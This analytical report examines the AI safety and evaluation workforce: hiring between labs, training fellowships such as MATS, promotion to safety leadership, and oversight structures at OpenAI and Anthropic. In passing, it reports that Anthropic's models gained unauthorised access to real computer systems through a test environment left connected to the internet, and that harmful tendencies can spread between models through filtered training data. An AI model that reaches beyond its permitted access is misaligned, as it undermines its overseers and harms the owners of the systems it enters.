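AI evaluators depend on their employers in similar ways, for computing power, test software, colleagues who know its faults, and access to models. An evaluator who leaves a developer for a small nonprofit loses much of this support, like an analyst who leaves a large bank, while one who moves in the other direction gains it. But the size of the fall in analysts' scores is a poor guide to how an evaluator's performance would change. Investors voted for analysts partly on accessibility and service, so an analyst's score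 could fall even if the research was as good as before.

Bidwell's results may carry over better, because he found the same pattern of higher pay and lower ratings for outside hires at a second investment bank and at a publishing company. But he compared them with insiders who were ready for the job. A new evaluation team may have nobody to promote, in which case it must choose between an outside hire and an empty post. Bidwell also left out the cost of training insiders for promotion, and he suggested that firms may have to hire from outside when demand for a skill grows very fast.

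The two-year adjustment is hard to apply to fast-growing AI organisations. In an organisation that doubles every year, two years is more than twice the median tenure, so many hires would still be learning when they became senior staff. But a young organisation has fewer settled procedures to learn and its other staff are also new, so an outsider might catch up sooner there than at a bank.

Hiring a prominent person can also affect existing staff. Research by Matteo Prato and Fabrizio Ferraro, described in IESE Insight, found that lower-status analysts may lose resources and perform worse after their employer hires a star. In an AI safety team, the equivalent would be a new lead whose projects take computing time from colleagues' projects.

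### OpenAI's Head of Preparedness

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 3 February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro of Anthropic would fill the advertised post, which offered base pay of up to $555,000 a year. Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role" and said that OpenAI would soon be working with extremely powerful models. OpenAI had recently disclosed that a new coding model received a "high" risk rating in cyber security tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

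Scandinaro had been at Anthropic for about nine months, according to the LinkedIn profile that Mint cited. Before that, he spent almost three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on synthetic data (artificially generated training material) for its Gemini models. He had also worked at Palantir, Unity Technologies and Everyday Robots. Tang reported that he had been on an AI safety team at Anthropic. On this record, he had spent less than a year in a safety role after a much longer career in technology, although a LinkedIn profile can leave out relevant work.

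He also appears to have moved up while changing employer, which is unusual. Bidwell's interviews suggested that the bank preferred outsiders who had already worked at a similar level. Wharton alumni told him in a survey that moving to another firm had brought them more pay but not a promotion, according to Wharton's *What Prof. Matthew Bidwell's Research Reveals About Career Mobility*. Someone who does both has to learn a new organisation and a bigger job at once. Even insiders at the bank did little better than outside hires when they changed rank and department together.

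OpenAI announced the team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then reassigned him to work on AI reasoning, and other researchers left soon afterwards. In August 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described a report that the company had broken up the team in a restructuring. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the report came from the Financial Times, which dated the change to July, but OpenAI disputed it and said that the team remained. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI broke up the team within six months of hiring its new leader, which left him little time to use his experience. Even if the team survived, it is too early to judge his appointment.

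### Does hiring from another safety team add anything?

When OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, the number of people in the field did not change. Anthropic had one fewer person, and if it replaced him with someone from an independent evaluator, the evaluator would then have the vacancy. The chain ends only when an employer hires from outside the field or leaves a post empty. The empty post is likely to be at an employer that cannot match the others' pay, so a rich developer that hires from another developer may indirectly leave a government institute or a nonprofit short of staff.

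Changing employers also takes time away from the work. If evaluators need close to two years to reach full performance after a move, someone who moves every two years will spend most of a career below it. Some safety funding also goes to employers bidding against each other for the same people. Higher pay may eventually attract newcomers, but they still have to learn the work.

The usual reply is that a person may achieve more in a better-placed post. A researcher might get more computing and stronger models to study, or a say in whether the company releases a model. Suppose that a person's work is worth a per year in the old post and b per year in the new one, that the move costs c in lost work, and that the person stays for T years. Ignoring any replacement, the field gains if:

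T × (b − a) > c

If a person loses the equivalent of half a year of their old output while settling in and stays for two years, the new post has to make them at least 25 per cent more productive to make up for the loss. The required gain is smaller if the old employer can find a capable replacement from outside the field.

The studies of analysts support only part of this reply. Star analysts who moved to the largest banks generally kept up their performance but did not improve. However, they did the same job at both firms. A researcher who takes an oversight role gains authority that the old job did not carry, and the studies don't measure how much difference that authority makes.

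The reply is stronger for a single senior post than for a whole team. One departure reduced Anthropic's safety staff by less than 1 per cent, even by Glass.ai's count, while OpenAI needed someone to run its work on severe risks. The move could have been worthwhile if the post carried real influence. But if every employer tried to double its safety staff by hiring from the others, most would fail, because doubling the total requires people from other kinds of work.

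### Anthropic's transfer of engineers

Anthropic found experienced people among its own product staff. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which its security team began in early April 2026. The company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it returned to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

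The transfer involved more people than Glass.ai had counted in all of Anthropic's safety roles a month earlier. Hiring 150 security engineers would probably have taken much longer, and the new hires would have had to learn Anthropic's systems, which the product engineers already knew. At the bank Bidwell studied, people who transferred at the same rank did better at first than outside hires, even though many of the transfers had performed poorly in their previous jobs.

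Much of the work suited general engineers. They and their colleagues reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default, and retired old infrastructure. The company made these claims itself and gave no figures for how much safer its systems became.

Anthropic moved 150 engineers to the effort, but acknowledged that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. As a result, it did not prevent three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. In these, its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after someone mistakenly left a third-party test environment connected to the internet. People with long experience of outside evaluations might have noticed the gap, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

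Anthropic also dealt with a shortage of reviewers by giving them less to review. Its staff were producing reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards, faster than reviewers could check them. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems. A pause like this lets experienced staff catch up without the company adding supervisors, but it slows development.

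Few other organisations could transfer staff in this way. A small evaluator such as METR has no large product division to take people from, so it can only borrow them from a bigger organisation, as NASA borrowed Air Force officers in the 1960s.

### Are managers scarcer than researchers?

80,000 Hours argues that management is now the main limit on growth. It bases this on two surveys of AI safety employers, its own and a grantmaker's. Both found that the hardest posts to fill were in senior management and operations, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and programme manager. One expert said that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer people want the job.

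The ideal candidate has already taken an organisation from a handful of staff to 30 or more, or from 30 to 100 or more. Such a person would know how to set up hiring, pay and supervision before their absence caused a crisis. One AI safety nonprofit mentioned in the guide plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year. If it loses 15 per cent of its current staff in that time, it will have to hire 46 people, more than it employs now. A good researcher who has never run a recruitment round is poorly prepared to manage that.

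The managers Penrose thought were scarce were people who knew a particular firm, but 80,000 Hours wants new managers to know the whole field before they arrive. It gives three reasons. Senior managers must make decisions that depend on beliefs about AI, such as how to budget if very powerful systems may arrive within a few years. People who share an organisation's aims tend to enjoy the work more and do it better. Existing staff are also often too busy to teach new managers about the field.

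These requirements cause part of the shortage. Outsiders have few ways to show good judgement about AI safety without first working in it, which the guide calls a "chicken and egg" problem. 80,000 Hours says that many organisations have responded by promoting early-career employees instead of hiring managers from outside. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. Employers who make that choice evidently consider management experience hard to find but less important than knowledge of the field.

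A post can also be hard to fill without being the most valuable one. Employers may struggle to hire a chief operating officer because they want an unusual combination of skills, because they offer less than experienced managers can earn elsewhere, or because they are poor at recruiting. The surveys measure hiring difficulty, so they cannot show whether another manager would lead to more safety work than another researcher. A manager probably would in a team with more first-year staff than its supervisors can teach, but a specialist would be worth more in a well-run team that lacks someone who understands biological weapons.

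### The Manhattan Project as a model

*Industrializing a small field*, an essay posted on the online forum LessWrong in August 2026, proposes that AI safety funders stop waiting for applications and approach senior researchers in related subjects directly. Its model is Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organised American scientific research in the Second World War.

According to the essay, British scientists realised that an atomic bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, not tons. The head of the American uranium committee put their report in his safe and told nobody. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States and pressed people there until the finding got attention. The author thinks the greatest step came when Vannevar Bush obtained authority and money from President Roosevelt and personally recruited a handful of academics, who mobilised the other physicists.

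The main events are real, but the delay happened inside Bush's own organisation, about a year after he had gained his authority and recruited his senior colleagues. Roosevelt approved Bush's proposal for a National Defense Research Committee in June 1940, and the uranium committee then became part of it. The British reports went into the safe in 1941. Although Bush had recruited well at the top, a weak appointment lower down still held up the most important finding. The story of the safe comes from Oliphant, who is not a neutral witness.

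The description "handful of academics" is also loose. The essay's footnote names the presidents of MIT and Harvard, a dean at the California Institute of Technology, and Frank Jewett, who chaired the board of Bell Labs. These men ran large institutions and could commit laboratories and staff to the work. Bush's choice of them supports hiring experienced managers at least as well as it supports recruiting leading specialists.

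The figure of a few kilograms leaves out the hardest part of the project, which was obtaining the uranium-235. The British committee's report of July 1941 estimated that a bomb would need about 11 kilograms of it. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, and separating it required enormous factories. The US Army took over the work in 1942 under Leslie Groves, who had supervised the construction of the Pentagon. At its peak the project employed roughly 125,000 people, most of whom built or operated the factories. AI evaluation has no stage at which thousands of people can follow a design that a few experts have worked out.

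Bush also had advantages that AI safety funders lack. The country already had many trained physicists, and the war gave them a strong reason to change their work. Their success was easy to recognise, because anyone could see whether a bomb exploded. Evaluation work has no test as clear, so a funder would find it harder to tell which recruits were doing well.

The evidence that AI safety funders recruit too passively is thin. The essay's example is Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, two cryptographers who wrote about "covert adversaries", people who will cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. Researchers who study how to verify compliance with AI agreements have adopted the idea, but the essay's author found no public sign that a funder had offered the two men money to continue. A funder could easily have approached them privately. The author also acknowledges in a footnote that the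 Alignment Project, a British research fund, already pays several cryptographers, though only one of its grants is explicitly for verification.

The proposal to pay whole computer science research groups to change their subject is stronger than the historical evidence offered for it. Such a group would keep its supervisors, equipment and habits of working together, which analysts lost when they moved alone to smaller banks. Paying such groups would also add people to the field without taking them from another safety team. But the members would still have to learn how AI models behave, and they would remain in their universities. The arrangement could produce useful research within a few years, but it would not give UK AISI or METR more people to test the next model.

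## How are newcomers trained for safety and evaluation work?

Many newcomers train through a fellowship, a temporary paid placement in which they carry out a research project with an experienced researcher as their mentor. The best-documented fellowship is MATS, a nonprofit programme based mainly in Berkeley and London. Stanford students started it in late 2021, and it had 631 alumni when it advertised its winter 2027 programme.

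Adam Kaufman joined an AI safety reading group at Harvard and met Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, at a retreat. He then applied to MATS, spent his fellowship at Redwood, took time off from his degree and stayed on as technical staff. His story comes from Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Asya Bergal is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, and says she partly cherry-picked her examples.

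### From application to job

A newcomer who wanted to start at MATS in January 2027 had to apply by 6 September 2026. MATS asks for written answers and two referees, and sets a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants who want to run experiments on AI models then take tests of research judgement and programming. Those who pass apply to "streams", in which one or more mentors pursue a shared research agenda. The mentors interview some applicants or give them a trial task, and rank those they would like to work with. Applicants rank the streams too, and MATS uses both rankings to make offers in November. The twelve-week programme starts about nineteen weeks after the application deadline.

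MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of internal records, covers the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. An AI model screened out about 10 per cent of them. Further scoring, also relying on an AI model, reduced the number to 804. Mentors invited 519 to an interview or trial task and ranked 189, and MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7 per cent of all applicants.

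The tests may do little to pick out the best researchers. MATS (2026) compared application data with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. In three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted who got a place but had almost no correlation with the ratings. The application data as a whole explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort.

The results are weak partly because mentors rated only the applicants who got in. If people with low coding scores rarely get in, the fellows' scores will all be fairly high, and differences between those scores may predict little even if the test keeps out people who can't program. The ratings are also crude, since mentors tended to mark a fellow high on everything or low on everything.

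The fellow and the mentor usually agree on a project within the first few weeks of the programme. MATS (2026) describes two milestones, which in the past were a research plan and a poster presentation. Each fellow also has a research manager, who checks on progress, comments on plans and helps when a project stalls. This saves mentors some time. In the winter of 2023–24, the median mentor told MATS that research management had helped them get 10 per cent more done.

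Twelve weeks is a short time for research. One MATS mentor complained in an online discussion that most posters at a recent symposium showed fairly shallow investigations. The mentor thought fellows' careers benefit most from results they can show, even when a mentor would prefer that they spend the time thinking.

Fellows can still produce striking results. An Anthropic fellowship project found that a preference for owls can pass from one model to another through training data made up of number sequences. Anthropic reports that harmful tendencies can spread in the same way, even when the data is rigorously filtered, but only if both models share a base model.

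About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, working more independently. To get this extension, they need their mentor's endorsement and a good blind review of their two milestones. Training therefore lasts nine to fifteen months for most fellows. Some later join the organisation where they trained, as Kaufman did, and others start their own. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate and spent early 2023 at MATS, where he found some of his first colleagues, before founding Apollo Research.

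### How three programmes compare

Anthropic launched its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months and has five tracks, including safety, security and economics. Applicants need strong Python skills but not a doctorate or machine learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). LASR Labs, in London, puts newcomers into teams of four, and each team writes a paper with one supervisor.

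The pay figures for Anthropic come from Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. The figure for LASR comes from Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, and needs confirmation. Anthropic's acceptance rate is based on one fellow's public announcement, around late 2025, that the company had chosen 32 people from more than 2,000 applications.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | LASR Labs |
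|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, plus 6 to 12 months for most fellows | 4 months | 12 weeks (2024) |
| Pay | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel (winter 2027) | $3,850 a week in the US, £2,310 in the UK (2026) | £11,000 in total (unconfirmed) |
| Supervision | About 120 fellows and 100 mentors (summer 2026) | Ratio not known | 4 people per supervisor (2024) |
| Share of applicants accepted | 5.7% (summer 2026) | Less than 1.6% (one fellow's account) | Not known |

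Anthropic pays about 2.6 times as much per month as MATS, although MATS also covers living costs. A newcomer with offers from both has a strong reason to choose Anthropic. The supervision ratios are harder to interpret. MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows, but many of the mentors supervise alongside jobs at developers and research organisations. A LASR supervisor has four people to supervise, but can explain something to all of them at once, and they can help each other.

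Training at a developer may not involve its newest models. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces. OpenAI's safety fellows, whose programme began in September 2026, have no access to the company's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Someone who later takes a job testing unreleased models will still have to learn to work with early versions and internal tools.

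### What happens to the alumni

MATS says that 75 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. An earlier figure was 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025. MATS does not say how it calculated the 75 per cent, which depends on the jobs it counted. In an older MATS survey, three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities (making models more powerful). Two of them worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two also did alignment work. MATS might include both if it counted everyone at "safety organisations", but might leave one out if it counted only people in safety roles.

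More than 35 per cent of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company full time to work on safety. Anthropic later advertised that 25 to 50 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. LASR Labs reported in 2024 that three alumni of its previous cohort were at UK AISI and another was on the OpenAI team that tests for dangerous capabilities. All four joined government or company teams that need evaluators, but LASR chose which alumni to mention, so they may not be typical.

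Because of selection bias, none of these figures shows how much difference the training made. A programme that accepts about one applicant in seventeen chooses able and determined people, many of whom might have found such work anyway. Suppose that 75 of every 100 MATS fellows enter the field after attending. If 50 would have done so anyway, the programme has added 25 people, but if 70 would have, it has added only five.

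Kaufman's case shows how hard it is to tell what leads to a hire. He said he would not have taken a job at Redwood without the chance to intern there. But he also thought he probably owed the job to a conversation with Shlegeris before he applied to MATS.

To measure its effect, a programme would have to compare its fellows with similar people who did not get a place. MATS, Anthropic and LASR Labs give no such comparison with their outcome figures. MATS could make one with fairly little effort. In summer 2026 it put 63 applicants on a waiting list after mentors had ranked them, and in two years it could check how many of those who never got a place work in the field. The comparison would still overstate MATS's effect somewhat, because mentors ranked the successful applicants higher. Drawing lots for the last few places would remove that bias.

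In 2025 MATS asked its alumni what they had gained from the programme. Of the 123 who answered, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Successful alumni were probably more likely to answer, but the replies suggest that a fellowship works partly as a credential. In separate interviews, five people who hire for AI safety organisations described screening questions that favoured candidates who knew the field's events and programmes. A credential helps its holder get a job, but it doesn't add to the field's talent if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

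### The shortage of mentors

The 63 people on the waiting list are the clearest evidence that MATS turns away able applicants, since at least one mentor ranked each of them. MATS may turn away more able applicants than that, because a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank twenty.

Each experienced researcher can supervise only a few people alongside their own work. This is the usual explanation for the shortage of mentors, but MATS has had plenty of volunteers. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows between them, when the programme expected to accept 80. An organiser later said that MATS had accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent for winter 2026. It chooses mentors partly on experts' opinions of their research. MATS is therefore short of mentors it rates highly, and of the money and staff to support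 more fellows.

MATS has moved from two programmes a year to three, starting with its first autumn cohort in 2026. This creates more places, but mentors who take part in all three will have less time for their own research.

Low acceptance rates are weaker evidence of wasted talent than the waiting list is. People apply repeatedly and to several programmes, so a few hundred unsuccessful applicants can account for thousands of rejections. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 per cent of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. In the MATS records, returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly because they were more likely to get through the early stages. These records do not support some recruiters' argument that good candidates soon find a place and the people who keep applying are the weak ones.

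Selection also takes up mentors' time. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a 2024 application in which twelve mentors offered interviews and five were willing to take the applicant. The applicant spent 31 hours on the process, with nine interviews in a single week, but then chose a different opportunity, so each mentor had spent time on someone who never became a fellow.

### Paying for answers instead of supervising people

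*Industrializing a small field*, the essay that proposed paying whole research groups to change subject, cites Boyd Kane's "AI Safety has a scaling problem" for the claim that fellowships reject more than 95 per cent of qualified applicants. Kane argues more carefully that an acceptance rate below 5 per cent is bad only if more than 5 per cent of applicants could make useful progress in the role. Kane thinks more than 5 per cent could, because mentors have publicly remarked on how strong their applicants are.

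Kane supports fellowships, and was about to start one at MATS, but doubts that they can grow enough to meet demand. Programmes such as MATS produce a fairly small number of people whom employers trust, while online courses teach many people but give employers less information about them. Kane also proposes research bounties. Researchers would post open questions on a public website, organisations would offer money for answers to the ones they cared about, and anyone could try to answer them. Newcomers could also see from the bounties which questions experts consider worth several months' work, and a good answer would impress employers.

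Someone would have to check the answers. Kane suggests that the researcher who asked the question might do it, but recognises that poor submissions could overwhelm them. The alternative is a prediction market, where people bet on whether something will happen. An organisation would bet that no paper answering the question would reach a set number of citations. A researcher who had written such a paper would bet against this just before publishing, and would collect the organisation's money if the paper reached that number.

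A mentor at MATS replied that bounties would hardly reduce the load on researchers because checking answers takes so long. Important questions are also hard to define precisely enough for a bounty. The mentor expected an hour of supervising fellows to produce more research than an hour of setting and judging bounties. Another reader pointed out that researchers have to pay rent while they work, but a bounty is paid only after the work is done. A third disliked using citations because they favour people with academic contacts, and because a year is a long time to wait for a verdict.

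These objections are strong for open-ended research and weaker for tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as finding a way past a model's safeguards. Bug bounties already rely on such checks, since a reviewer can often confirm a flaw by repeating the attack. But bounties mainly reward people who can already work alone. A newcomer who chooses a bad method might learn only that the answer was wrong, whereas a mentor could have pointed out the mistake early on.

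### Research teams or training programmes?

Bergal wants more experienced and capable people to work on what she calls capacity building: programmes, events and writing that bring others into the field. She argues that many of the people METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI and Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring would achieve more by founding or helping to build organisations that do this. Persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles your lifetime's effect and takes only a small part of your time.

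The argument depends on how easily programmes can change people's careers. Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to. Sixty per cent named something her team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, by 25 per cent, while only 2 per cent named MATS, which was then very new.

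Bergal acknowledges that her team found some respondents through organisations that do capacity building, and that people answering a funder's survey may think of what that funder supports. The survey also has a selection problem, as the alumni figures do. It covered people who had entered the field or were likely to, so it could not show how many others attended the same groups but did something else.

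Some people who like Bergal's proposal have reservations. Shlegeris told her that he did not know how many of the new recruits were capable of this work, but that any who were should strongly consider it. He thought it very unclear whether MATS or Redwood had the better approach to producing more safety research. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed with Bergal but stressed that researchers should spend more of their own time on capacity building. His version fits the shortage of mentors better, because a researcher who stays can take on a fellow, while one who leaves to run a programme stops producing research and may stop supervising it.

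A reader of Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half the people who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Someone replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year, but neither had systematic data.

Kairos, a training organisation founded in 2024, is acting on Bergal's view with $50 million from her employer. It supports university groups and runs SPAR, a remote programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors. SPAR's latest round received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos says many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of good ones also rose.

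Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 when it announced the grant later that year, and planned to have 18 by the end of December. At 12, it had at least three newcomers for every person who was there in January, well above the ratio at an organisation that doubles in a year. If it reaches 18, at most one-sixth of its staff will have been there in January. Kairos also plans to hire research managers to support the less experienced mentors who teach newcomers in SPAR.

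Kairos counts about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff checked each case by hand. This method is better than an opt-in survey, but Kairos does not say how many participants it searched for, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. Kairos believes its programmes were the main cause of a large fraction of the moves, partly because many of the people had no contact with other programmes, but it has no comparison group.

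A rough calculation still gives Bergal's argument some support. Kairos has probably used about ten years of staff time since 2024. If seven out of eight of those people would have entered the field anyway, Kairos has added ten people to it, or one for each year of staff time. That is a good return if the recruits stay for several years and become as useful as the staff who recruited them. However, the calculation leaves out the time of SPAR's mentors, which may well exceed the staff time.

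Kairos also estimates that its most promising participants now start having an effect within five to nine months, compared with the one to three years it once expected. It attributes the change mainly to urgency, as more people leave university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. The estimate is therefore evidence that some people are entering the field sooner, but not that they are learning the work faster.

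### The first months in a job

Much less is public about what happens after a newcomer joins. No published account appears to describe how METR, Apollo Research or UK AISI introduce new evaluators to the work, whether they pair each one with a colleague, or how long newcomers wait before working on a live test of an unreleased model.

The closest evidence comes from another Anthropic programme, which pays scientists to build tests of how well Claude models reason. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes a week of orientation, followed by work in small groups that meet Anthropic's researchers weekly. More than 20 people joined a 2026 pilot, and Anthropic says it already uses their tests and data in Claude's training and in its internal science evaluations.

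Within a year, people new to a developer can produce evaluations that it uses. But Anthropic looks for scientists with doctorates and professional experience, and offers them at least $100,000 for four months, about 50% more than its safety fellows receive. The scientists' tests also measure scientific ability rather than danger. Someone who has never run an experiment would probably need longer, especially if a mistake could affect a decision to release a model.

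A fellowship can serve as an induction if the fellow later joins the same organisation. This might shorten the roughly two years that outside hires took to catch up at the bank Bidwell studied. Kaufman already knew something of how Redwood worked when it hired him. Anthropic's safety fellows get to know its researchers but work mostly outside its internal systems, so they would still have to learn those systems if hired.

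## How quickly are people promoted to lead safety work, and who chooses them?

Some people lead a safety or evaluation team within about three years of starting such work. The public record covers only a handful of these careers, often because a journalist wrote about someone who had just resigned or was strikingly young. These cases are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how long people usually take to become team leads.

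### Careers of safety and evaluation leads

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as an AI safety analyst in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. He took the post after Lilian Weng left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. His work covered aligning models and testing them for dangerous abilities, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Heidecke told colleagues in July 2026 that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at the company, became interim head.

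Heidecke was promoted in a year when OpenAI lost many of its safety staff. Jan Leike, the head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. When that many people leave, lead posts open sooner for those who stay.

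Joshua Achiam had been at OpenAI for about seven years when Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead a new mission alignment team. Its job was to promote the company's stated aim of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist" and left in July.

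Beth Barnes came to lead safety work by founding METR on her own rather than through promotion, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, TIME reported. She was 24 or 25 at the time. Xander Davies was leading UK AISI's red team at 25, in May 2026, according to The Indian Express. He had worked there for at most two and a half years, because the institute was only that old.

Heidecke's three years are close to the 2.4 years that the formula predicts for an organisation that doubles every year and promotes only from within, by seniority alone. But one career is not enough to test the formula, and Achiam's seven years at the same company would count against it.

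### Who makes the appointments

At OpenAI, management appears to choose the people who run safety work. Altman announced the appointments of Achiam and Dylan Scandinaro, the head of preparedness. He said Scandinaro was the best candidate he had met, which suggests that he took part in the choice. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced Jain's appointment in a memo to staff, according to a Wired report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The company was still looking for a permanent head at the time. A month later a spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", which may mean that she had been given the permanent post or may be a shortened form of her title.

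The safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, led by Zico Kolter, has the final say on releasing new models, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano was joining the committee and the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. On joining the board, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

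PYMNTS' account of Chen's memo does not mention the committee having any role in choosing Jain or her new superior. If management made those appointments alone, the committee must judge each launch largely on evidence from people it did not choose. Christiano's experience matters because a director who has done the research himself is better able to notice what a summary has left out.

Anthropic has also looked outside the company for oversight. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its public mission, appointed Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Anthropic listed his earlier work at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and his four years on the Defense Policy Board. Someone who became an analyst three years ago could not have Fontaine's long experience of government decisions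 or Christiano's of AI safety research.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Some safety posts exist because a company promised them in a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company carries out the policy.

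Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief technology officer, was the company's first responsible scaling officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, replaced him in October 2024, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company also advertised for a head of responsible scaling to work on the policy. According to AI Productivity, a minor technology site, the faults that Anthropic acknowledged in its first year under the policy included evaluations that were three days late and unclear rules for documentation. Anthropic said these faults had posed little actual risk.

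While McCandlish held the post, employees could report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The reports went to him by default, but an employee who distrusted him could go to the board instead. The policy also required Anthropic to share its evaluation results with the board and the trust. These rules gave the officer a defined job and gave others some way to check his work.

A co-founder is much harder to dismiss than a recently promoted analyst, so he can more safely refuse a colleague's request. But Kaplan also directed the company's science, so he had to enforce limits on models that his own side of the company was building. The officer's power also depends on a policy that the company can change. Under the earlier rules, the board had to approve changes after consulting the trust. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026).

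### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive in July 2026. Mia Glaese, previously a vice president of research and the head of alignment, took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Jain reports to Glaese, and Glaese reports to Chen. Stan noted that OpenAI had made a similar change less than two years earlier.

In his memo, Chen argued that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them on shorter cycles. He told Wired in a statement that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This makes practical sense, because if a safety researcher finds a fault while a model is still in training, the research team may be able to change the data or the rewards. A week before release, the company can only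 add a filter, postpone the launch or accept the fault. A safety researcher who works closely with the research team is more likely to find the fault in time.

Critics want the head of safety to be able to overrule research, or at least appeal to someone above it. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, an essay in a little-known newsletter, argues that Chen blamed speed for the problem but did not propose slowing down. Before the reorganisation, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, although Micah Carroll, one of its safety researchers, noted publicly that the model could behave in worrying ways when it wrote software with little supervision. The essay argues that the new structure moves safety staff further from decisions about how often to release models.

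That last claim contradicts Chen's, and the organisation chart is not enough to show which is right. An executive with both jobs may hear about risks sooner but still have a reason to play them down, since a delay would set back her own research programme. The essay also does not describe the previous reporting line, so it does not show how much independence Heidecke had to lose. A better test would be whether safety staff changed or postponed more launches after July than before, and whether Jain could take an objection to the board's committee without Glaese's consent.

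Safety staff could work alongside researchers every day while someone outside the research division decided their pay, promotion and dismissal. They could then both learn about faults early and object to a launch without worrying that their own manager wanted it to go ahead.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team and passed responsibility for subjects such as biology and cyber security to senior staff in existing teams. Constantin repeated this account, then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cyber security, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. OpenAI gave the same statement to ETV Bharat for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).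 The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the denial.

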